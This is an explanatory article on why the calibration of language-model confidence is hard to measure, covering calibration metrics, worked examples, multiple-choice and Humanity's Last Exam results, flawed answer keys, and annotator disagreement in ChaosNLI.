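# Ground truth for model confidence: why calibration is hard to evaluate across tasks and subgroups

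## What calibration is and what it is measured against

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on 80 of the 100 days for which a weather service gave an 80% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that value. If it rains on only 60, the service is overconfident. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error, traces the idea to the forecasting literature of the 1970s and 1980s. Machine learning researchers adopted it later, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the calibration of neural networks had worsened even as their classification errors fell.

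Calibration matters in practice for language models, the systems that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the confidence given with each answer is trustworthy, a reader can use an answer marked 0.95 and check one marked 0.4. Developers rarely report calibration, however. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, reviewed the technical reports of major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration measurement in any of them. Calibration is also harder to measure than its definition suggests, because nobody observes the probability that a confidence is supposed to match.

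### Where a confidence comes from

Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a particular answer is correct, either given by the model or computed from it. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty, which is the spread of a model's predictions over all possible answers to a question.

One source of confidence is the model's token probabilities. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra word. It is also split among different phrasings of the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer with two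 separate probabilities. A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

An evaluator can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.75. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that this method assumes the variation among samples matches the model's degree of belief, which nothing about sampling guarantees. The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

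These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, and studies disagree about which is best. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all tuned with human feedback. Their stated numbers were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy). Matta and colleagues tested a newer open Qwen model on 1,500 short factual questions. Its stated numbers and its "True" probabilities both bunched near certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement among 16 samples was much better calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.25, against 0.70 or more for the other two methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the method that looks better can change with the measuring procedure, even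 when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless readers know which confidence measure the evaluators used.

### Calibration error on ten answers

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Real confidences rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its share of correct answers. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute difference between the two, with each bin weighted by its share of all answers.

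Suppose a model gives ten answers and the evaluator splits the range at 0.5.

| Bin | Confidence of correct answers | Confidence of wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.90 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 or below | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.35 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.15 |

The upper bin holds six of the ten answers and the lower bin holds four, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points, and is too high in the upper bin and too low in the lower bin.

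If all ten answers go into one bin, mean confidence is 0.68, accuracy is 0.60, and the error drops to 0.08, although the model has not changed. Overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others partly cancel, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that this can happen unseen inside any bin. Narrower bins reduce the cancelling but hold fewer answers, so chance affects their accuracy more. In the upper bin of this example, one answer turning out differently moves the accuracy by 17 points. Lin and colleagues report that the number of bins and how they are drawn can change which method ranks first. A better estimator does not fully remove the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the squared form of ECE can be relied on to approach the true value.

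### One outcome per input

Binning is used because real data usually has only one observed label per input. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one label does not reveal the probability behind it. If a model gives a company a 12% chance of default and the company defaults, the 12% may still have been right, and nobody can rerun the year to check. One can collect many companies with forecasts near 12% and see whether about 12% of them default, but this checks only the group's average.

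*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a toy example of how much calibration leaves open. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records from the two worlds look alike, so an observer could not tell them apart with any amount of outcome data. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated in both worlds, but in the second, every forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

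Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved a more general result about intervals guaranteed to contain a new input's true probability 90% of the time, whatever the data are like. If inputs never repeat exactly, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The intuition, as in the rain example, is that a world of fixed outcomes could have produced the same data. Where every true probability is 0.5, Barber's bound gives an average interval length of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more data do not shorten it.

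Estimating the probability of a single case requires an assumption, for instance that similar inputs have similar probabilities, so that similar cases can stand in for repetitions. The estimate then depends on which similarities count. Roth and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year. Her age group, blood-pressure group and occupation each have a different death rate, and combining everything the insurer knows about her leaves a group containing only Alice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats this problem as manageable, because different methods may be calibrated on different sets and one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, narrows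 the choice but doesn't settle it, since two models can both meet the requirement and still disagree widely about Alice.

Data can at least help resolve disagreement of that kind. Roth and colleagues show how to take two models that differ substantially on a large share of cases and find a group whose average outcome must contradict at least one of them. Correcting that model and repeating the process makes the two agree almost everywhere after a limited number of rounds. The procedure guarantees only agreement, and the models may agree well before they are accurate. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes a similar distinction, arguing that outcomes over many cases can discredit a forecaster, but that it makes no sense to judge forecasts as estimates of one person's "objective" risk.

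### A perfectly calibrated model that knows nothing

Because calibration concerns averages, a forecaster can achieve it without any information about particular cases. The model in the table got six of its ten answers right. If all its confidences were replaced with 0.6, every answer would fall in one bin with mean confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, and the ECE would be zero. Matta and colleagues work through the general case, in which always reporting a model's accuracy on a test as its confidence gives zero error on that test, whatever the accuracy is. But a user who sees 0.6 beside every answer cannot tell which four are wrong.

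On an easy test, a model can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting the same high confidence for every answer. If it answers 95% of the questions correctly and always reports 0.97, its ECE is 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about deceptively low values of this kind. The ECE of a constant confidence also depends on which questions are asked. A model that always reports 0.6 has an ECE of zero on a set where its accuracy is 0.6, but an ECE of 0.3 on a harder set where its accuracy is 0.3.

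The constant predictor lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the constant predictor. However, AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.71.

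Proper scoring rules measure both calibration and the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both give 0.25. Lin and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Allan Murphy that splits the Brier score into three terms. The reliability term is zero under perfect calibration, the resolution term improves the score when the forecaster separates easy cases from hard ones, and the third term depends only on the base rate.

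The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.240 of the uninformative constant, because the two confident errors add so much to it. Replacing the confidences with the observed accuracies, 0.67 in the upper bin and 0.50 in the lower, improves the score to 0.233. The original confidences therefore carried a little information about which answers were right, but miscalibration worsened the score by more than that information improved it.

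The choice of measure can also change which confidence signal performs best on real models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared signals for a small OpenAI model on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Agreement among samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, the model's stated numerical confidence worked best for discarding doubtful answers, and a combination of signals was best calibrated. However, 50 questions are too few to establish a reliable ranking, and all the differences were within wide margins of error.

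The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Expected log loss is the sum of two parts: the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the loss that even the true probabilities would incur. It therefore doesn't measure the distance from the truth alone. On flips of a fair coin, the best possible forecaster always reports 0.5 and has a log loss of 0.69. On a task where one outcome has a 95% chance every time, a forecaster who reports 0.70 has a lower expected log loss, 0.40, despite being 25 percentage points off.

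Dai and colleagues point out that without the true probabilities, nobody knows how much of a given loss is irreducible. Comparing two models on the same inputs is safer, because the irreducible part is the same for both and cancels out of the difference in expected loss. Apart from chance variation in the observed labels, such a comparison shows which model is closer to the true probabilities, but not how close either one is.

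### Uncertainty in the world and lack of knowledge

The irreducible part comes from aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further data would improve on a forecast of 50%. A model that splits its confidence evenly between two candidate capitals of a country has epistemic uncertainty, which checking an atlas would resolve. Calibration requires half of the answers with confidence 0.5 to be correct, whichever kind of uncertainty is involved. The distinction still matters to someone deciding what to do next, because looking things up reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

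The phrase "true probability" is hard to apply to factual questions. A given answer about a country's capital is either right or wrong, so its probability of being correct is 1 or 0, and Matta and colleagues accordingly treat all the uncertainty in such cases as epistemic. A confidence of 0.8 can then match a frequency only over a collection of questions. For forecasts, the line between epistemic uncertainty and chance depends on the information available. Whether a company defaults next year may be largely a matter of chance to someone who has read a one-page memo, but much less so to its accountant.

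Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to measure separately. A standard formula starts from many plausible models, counts the average uncertainty within each as aleatoric, and counts the disagreement between them as epistemic. Lin and colleagues observe that a deployed language model is a single model, so there is no disagreement to measure and the formula counts all of its uncertainty as aleatoric, including any that comes from lack of knowledge. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) considers a learner that has ruled out all but two models, which are certain of opposite answers. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible under the disagreement formula, but close to zero under definitions that count the remaining models.

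### What stands in for the true probability

Evaluators usually cannot observe the true probability, so they compare confidence with a reference value. For an exam, this is the answer key. For sentences that people read differently, it is the spread of labels from many annotators, and for a translation, it is a set of acceptable versions. A short written answer needs a human or machine judge to decide whether its wording counts as correct, and a long answer needs a verdict on each of its parts. When an overall figure might hide differences between topics, languages or people, the reference value is the accuracy within a subgroup. Evaluators can compare confidence with the exact class probability only in a simulated world whose makers specified every probability.

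When a model writes freely, it is unclear what its probabilities should match. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* that developers often train models on text as people happened to write it, while users are often more interested in the distribution of good text. Even with a target chosen, computing an exact ECE over all possible strings is infeasible. Hu and colleagues distinguish four targets: a distribution that the prompt specifies (a coin with a 70% chance of heads), the correctness of a claim, a reference distribution over valid answers, and the success of the model's own actions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies another target, which is that the unpredictability of a model's own text should equal its log loss on human text.

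When a model is asked to name a city, how well calibrated it is depends on the target distribution. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that the four most frequent cities made up 74% of samples from Google's Gemma-3-27B, and that retraining cut that share to 15% or 24%, depending on the method. The retrained model is closer to the target if every city should be equally likely. But if the target is how often people would name each city, a heavy concentration on a few famous ones could be correct. The request does not specify a target, and no observed outcome will show which one is right.

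## Multiple-choice exams

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice exams. The model picks one of a few options, the probability it assigns to that option's letter can serve as its confidence, and the evaluator checks the choice against an answer key.

### Early results and the effect of post-training

The best-known early study of calibration on such exams, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It used several question sets, including MMLU, a widely used collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The largest models were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported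 a similar improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Options to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had only been pre-trained to predict the next token of existing text. Pre-training minimizes log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a model does best by giving each token its true probability. Developers then post-train models to be helpful, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer, which gives a model no incentive to keep its probabilities accurate. OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on MMLU before and after post-training. According to 1cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*, the pre-trained model's option probabilities tracked its accuracy closely, and post-training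 weakened the match. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes one proposed explanation, called "preference collapse", in which training toward the preferred answer lowers the probability of other answers that might be right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports the point about proper scoring rules with a comparison of three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained with Direct Preference Optimization. This method teaches a model to favor the preferred answer in each of many pairs and does not use a proper loss. Post-training does not always worsen calibration, though. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which tested models that answer questions about images, fine-tuning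 improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with human feedback by raising its temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities. A temperature of 2.5 turns a two-way split of 0.99 to 0.01 into 0.86 to 0.14 without changing which option ranks first. The same temperature worked on three different tests. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the pre-trained model's confidence to correct the post-trained model's, without an answer key. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, this cut the ECE of a post-trained Llama model from 25% to 5%.

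### Eleven models on five question sets

More recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) explains why token probabilities have become less useful. Models now tend to reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it is almost certain to give "C" as its final answer, however doubtful the reasoning was. The early finding of good calibration and the later finding of overconfidence can both be true, because the first concerns token probabilities and the second concerns stated confidence, measured on differently trained models.

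Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the probability of the option it chose. The table shows averages over the eleven models, calculated from each model's results.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
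|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions, four options | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT reading | Questions on a passage, four options | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT reasoning | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test, five options | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating an answer supplied with the question | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

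The paper's headline figures for the models are 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting each set in the table equally gives lower averages, 84% and 77%, which also show overconfidence. The size of the gap depends on the choice of sets, and an evaluator using only SciQ and the SAT passages would have concluded that language models are underconfident.

HaluEval has to be considered separately because the models did not choose the answers. Each model was given an answer, told that the answer was its own earlier one, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false, which fixed the "accuracy" at 52% for every model. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore measures how readily a model accepts the answers it is given. Average confidence was 96% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for OpenAI's o3.

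The LSAT average combines two different groups of models. Four models solved 95% or more of the puzzles, and their mean confidence of 94% was slightly too low. The other seven solved 37% on average, with a mean confidence of 78%. All the models got the same puzzles, so whether a question set produces overconfidence depends on how hard it is for the particular model. The model o3 was underconfident on all four sets where it chose its own answers, including by 22 points on the SAT passages.

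### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it.

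Noise of this kind can produce the effect even in a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose half of the questions on an exam are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. The model correctly classifies questions as easy or hard only three times out of four. Three quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are easy, so the right confidence for them is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85. For those it classifies as hard, the right confidence is 0.65. A model that reports these two numbers is perfectly calibrated.

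An evaluator who knows the true difficulty of each question then splits the questions into easy and hard. On the easy ones, the model reported 0.85 three quarters of the time and 0.65 otherwise, for a mean confidence of 0.80 against an accuracy of 0.95. On the hard ones, its mean confidence was 0.70 against an accuracy of 0.55. The model looks underconfident by 15 points on the easy half and overconfident by 15 on the hard half, even though it made the best possible use of the information it had. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because the best estimates based on a noisy signal lie closer to the overall average than the true values do.

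The artifact cannot explain everything in the table. It can explain miscalibration only when a model has no way of detecting how hard a question is. LSAT logic puzzles look different from science trivia questions, so a model that fails most of the puzzles could in principle report low confidence on all of them. Michael and colleagues also found the effect on LifeEval, a test they designed so that the wording of each question reveals how hard it is. They point to two causes, noise and a model's lack of relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. More careful reporting would not remove the second cause.

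### Humanity's Last Exam

The eleven models in that study all date from 2025 or earlier. Some later models have results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions written by subject experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of the questions are multiple-choice and the rest require a short exact answer, which another language model compares with the key. Each tested model outputs a confidence between 0% and 100%. Under the grading instructions, a missing confidence is recorded as 100%.

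The published figure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Large gaps therefore count more than they do in ECE. The table compares three models from the original paper with later models from the same companies. The later figures are Scale AI's February 2026 results, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

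| Company | Earlier model | Accuracy | RMS error | Later model | Accuracy | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 84% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 3% | 89% | GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% |

Calibration error fell by about 40 points in each case, but the models may not have become much better at judging their own answers. A model that always reports 95% confidence improves its calibration by getting more questions right. Between the two Gemini models, accuracy rose by 41 points and the error fell by 38, about what we would expect if stated confidence had not changed. For the other two companies' models, the error fell by 8 to 11 points more than accuracy rose, so stated confidence probably also fell somewhat.

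The way Phan and colleagues selected questions also inflated the early errors. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items. This filter included all three earlier models in the table. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with confidence 0.8 would get 200 wrong. On an exam of only those 200 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 80%. The filter did not include later models, though they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

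Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognize when such questions exceed their abilities. The questions do look difficult, so the selection effect only partly excuses the models' calibration error. Phan and colleagues also treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident invention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that either can occur without the other. A model that invents every answer and gives each a confidence of 0% has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always reports 0% has the maximum.

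### Faulty answer keys

So far the answer key has counted as the truth, but exam keys contain mistakes. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. From this sample they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed. Only 1.42% have a wrong answer in the key, while 1.54% have more than one correct option, 0.62% have no correct option, and 2.91% have unclear questions or options.

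The difference affects how well calibrated a model appears. Suppose a model answers 95% of sound questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.95 on every question. If it is marked wrong on every flawed question, it scores 0.95 × 0.935, or about 89%, and looks overconfident by 6 points. If only the wrong keys count against it, it scores about 94% and looks overconfident by 1 point. Its measured score would probably fall between these two figures, since a model can still match the key on an unclear question. Errors of this size are too small to explain a 25-point gap like the one on the LSAT puzzles, but they can obscure the differences between good models, several of which had an ECE of only 3 to 5% on SciQ.

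Flaws also cluster by subject. In virology, Gema and colleagues found problems in 57 of the 100 questions they checked, including 33 wrong answer keys. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on the virology questions as published and 93% on the sound ones. A confidence of 0.90 would have looked far too high against the first score and slightly too low against the second. A wrong key can also make a model look well calibrated when it is confident in a wrong answer. On flawed questions in law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often as on sound ones, possibly because they had memorized the published answers during training.

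Exams that keep only the questions models fail are especially prone to wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of the rest. Out of every 100 questions, the filter keeps 19 of the 95 with correct keys and nearly all of the 5 with wrong keys, because a correct answer to those 5 counts as a failure. About 21% of the surviving questions then have a wrong key, four times the original share, and only human review can lower that share. On HLE, reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

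Estimates of the error rate in the answer key vary with the method of checking. Phan and colleagues later audited samples of the exam and estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions. For a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18% when several reviewers and the question's author could discuss each case, and 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. Disagreement does not prove that the key is wrong, since one reviewer may know of an obscure paper that another has missed.

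Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *HLE-Verified* and repaired the exam. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They ran the same models on the text questions in both versions. The calibration error of GPT-5.2 fell from 45% to 36%, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 40% to 32%. On questions where they had changed the problem or the answer key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%.

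Correcting the exam thus removed about a fifth of the measured miscalibration on the whole exam, without any change to the models. This may overstate the effect of wrong answer keys, because Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find faulty questions and propose corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models' proposals could still have shifted the new key toward answers that models tend to give. Even on the corrected exam, the calibration error was above 30%, so the models were still very overconfident.

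### From options to open answers

A model that is well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, even one with a perfect key, may be poorly calibrated on questions without options, partly because it can no longer gain as much from guessing. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, so an average confidence of 0.70 matches its accuracy on the exam. Without the options, blind guesses almost never succeed, so accuracy falls to about 60% and the same confidence is about 10 points too high.

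Forced choice also limits the confidence values that an exam can test. The most probable of four options has a probability of at least 0.25, and the more probable of two has at least 0.5. A model with no idea of the answer should therefore report 0.25 on a four-option question. It should report close to zero for an open answer, but a multiple-choice exam cannot test whether it would.

Showing the model the answer options also helps its calibration. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, the model then only has to compare a few candidates, without judging whether any of them is right. When they tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply and calibration worsened. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, and including up to 20 solved examples in the prompt did not correct this bias.

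Kadavath and colleagues' models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. On a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong options, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without solved examples in the prompt, the probability it gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. They suggest that a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as plausible, whereas a wrong option written by someone else may be easy to reject. Calibration improved when the prompt included solved examples or several of the model's other attempts at the same question, though the attempts helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

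## Sentences on which a hundred annotators disagree

Experts can usually find the right answer to an exam question even when its key is wrong, but many judgments about language have no single right answer because careful readers can understand the same sentence differently. Natural language inference, a long-standing test of language understanding, includes many such judgments. A person or model reads two sentences and decides whether the second is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Given that a man running a marathon talks to his friend, all 100 annotators labeled "There is a man running" an entailment. But given that an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, annotators split almost evenly over "The woman is sewing," with 35 choosing entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

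### ChaosNLI

The makers of such tests often collect five labels per item and keep the one that most annotators chose, called the voted label. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items and published them as ChaosNLI. They took 3,113 items from two standard sets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing those on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The other 1,532 items come from a related task, picking the more likely explanation of a short story, and were not selected for disagreement. An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label.

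The new labels overturned the original majority label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second describes her as listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, so Nie and colleagues screened annotators with five easy questions. About 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI items failed. They also mixed in items on which nearly everyone had agreed, and blocked people who got too many of them wrong. A separate group then relabeled 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. On the SNLI items, the two groups' label distributions were 0.06 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, while the best language model of the time was 0.22 from the human distribution. On the MNLI items,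 no model came closer to the annotators' distribution than a predictor that gave all three labels equal probability.

The voted label was less stable than the label distribution. Even with 100 votes each, the two groups chose different labels for 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items. When the votes split almost evenly, a few of them decide the voted label but barely change the distribution.

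### A perfect predictor with a calibration error of 0.25

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the voted label is the wrong reference value for such items. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label an item neutral and 40 label it entailment. A predictor that matches this split exactly gives neutral a probability of 0.6, and its prediction counts as correct because the voted label is also neutral. On a set of 60/40 items, this predictor has an accuracy of 100% and a mean confidence of 0.6, so its calibration error is 0.4. It could remove the error only by giving neutral a probability of 1, even though 40 of the 100 annotators chose entailment.

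Baan and colleagues built this predictor, which they call an oracle, from the human labels on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared it with RoBERTa, a small language model trained on SNLI, before and after temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used to repair the calibration of a post-trained model. A classifier like RoBERTa computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. Accuracy doesn't change because the labels stay in the same order. Developers normally choose the T that minimizes log loss on a held-out set of labeled examples, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found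 that this simple correction was often the most effective.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the voted label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the voted label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean entropy error, ignoring sign | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Share of items with the human ranking | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance from the label distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

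The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, and scaled RoBERTa's is nearly perfect. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature of 2.0 using the test items, so 0.03 is a best case for temperature scaling.

The last three rows are the measures they propose instead. The entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus that of the label distribution. Entropy measures spread, so a negative value means that the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the annotators' labels. The ranking score is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators. The distribution error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. If annotators split 60/30/10 and the model gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the distance is (0.30 + 0.23 + 0.07)/2 = 0.30.

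The same numbers show why temperature scaling can fix ECE but barely change the distance. Scaling with T = 2 reduces the distance on the 60/30/10 item from 0.30 to 0.11. But if the model gives the same probabilities on an item with unanimous annotators, scaling increases the distance from 0.10 to 0.32. The average over the two items goes from 0.20 to 0.21. Baan and colleagues found this pattern in RoBERTa, where scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions but also the number of nearly perfect ones.

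The distribution error, which is the distance between a model's probabilities and the annotators' label distribution, is a proper scoring rule only if that label distribution is known. With one label per item, the expected distance is 1 minus the average probability given to the observed label. On a 60/40 item, reporting 0.6 gives an expected distance of 0.48, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.40, so the measure rewards overconfidence. A hundred labels per item make this problem small, but few datasets have so many. The Brier score and log loss are proper even with one label.

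### Predicting a person or predicting a vote

The oracle has a high ECE because its 0.6 is the probability that one randomly chosen annotator will say neutral, while ECE compares that number with how often neutral wins the vote. If each annotator chooses neutral with probability 0.6, neutral wins a vote of five people 68% of the time and a vote of 100 people 97% of the time. The right confidence in the voted label therefore depends on how many annotators vote, even though the right confidence in a single annotator's label stays at 0.6.

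Someone may still want to predict the vote. For example, a website that removes posts when most of its reviewers object needs to know the chance that most will object, and a forecast of 0.6 would be misleading if that chance is 0.97. Baan and colleagues' argument is strongest where the vote is used only to make the dataset easier to build and nobody will act on it.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same four researchers, identifies two legitimate uses of a model's probabilities: warning that the model may be wrong, and describing how people's answers vary. One set of probabilities cannot serve both uses. If a model gives three labels a third each, a reader cannot tell whether people disagree about the sentence or the model cannot classify it. The paper recommends using the probabilities to represent human variation and training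 a separate component to predict errors.

### Calibrating to a randomly chosen annotator

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps ECE but replaces the majority-vote label with a randomly drawn annotator's label. It averages this metric, called true-label ECE, over 100 draws per item. When annotators split 60/40, a majority-label prediction with confidence 0.6 is correct in 60% of draws, so the oracle, which reports the annotators' split, is calibrated.

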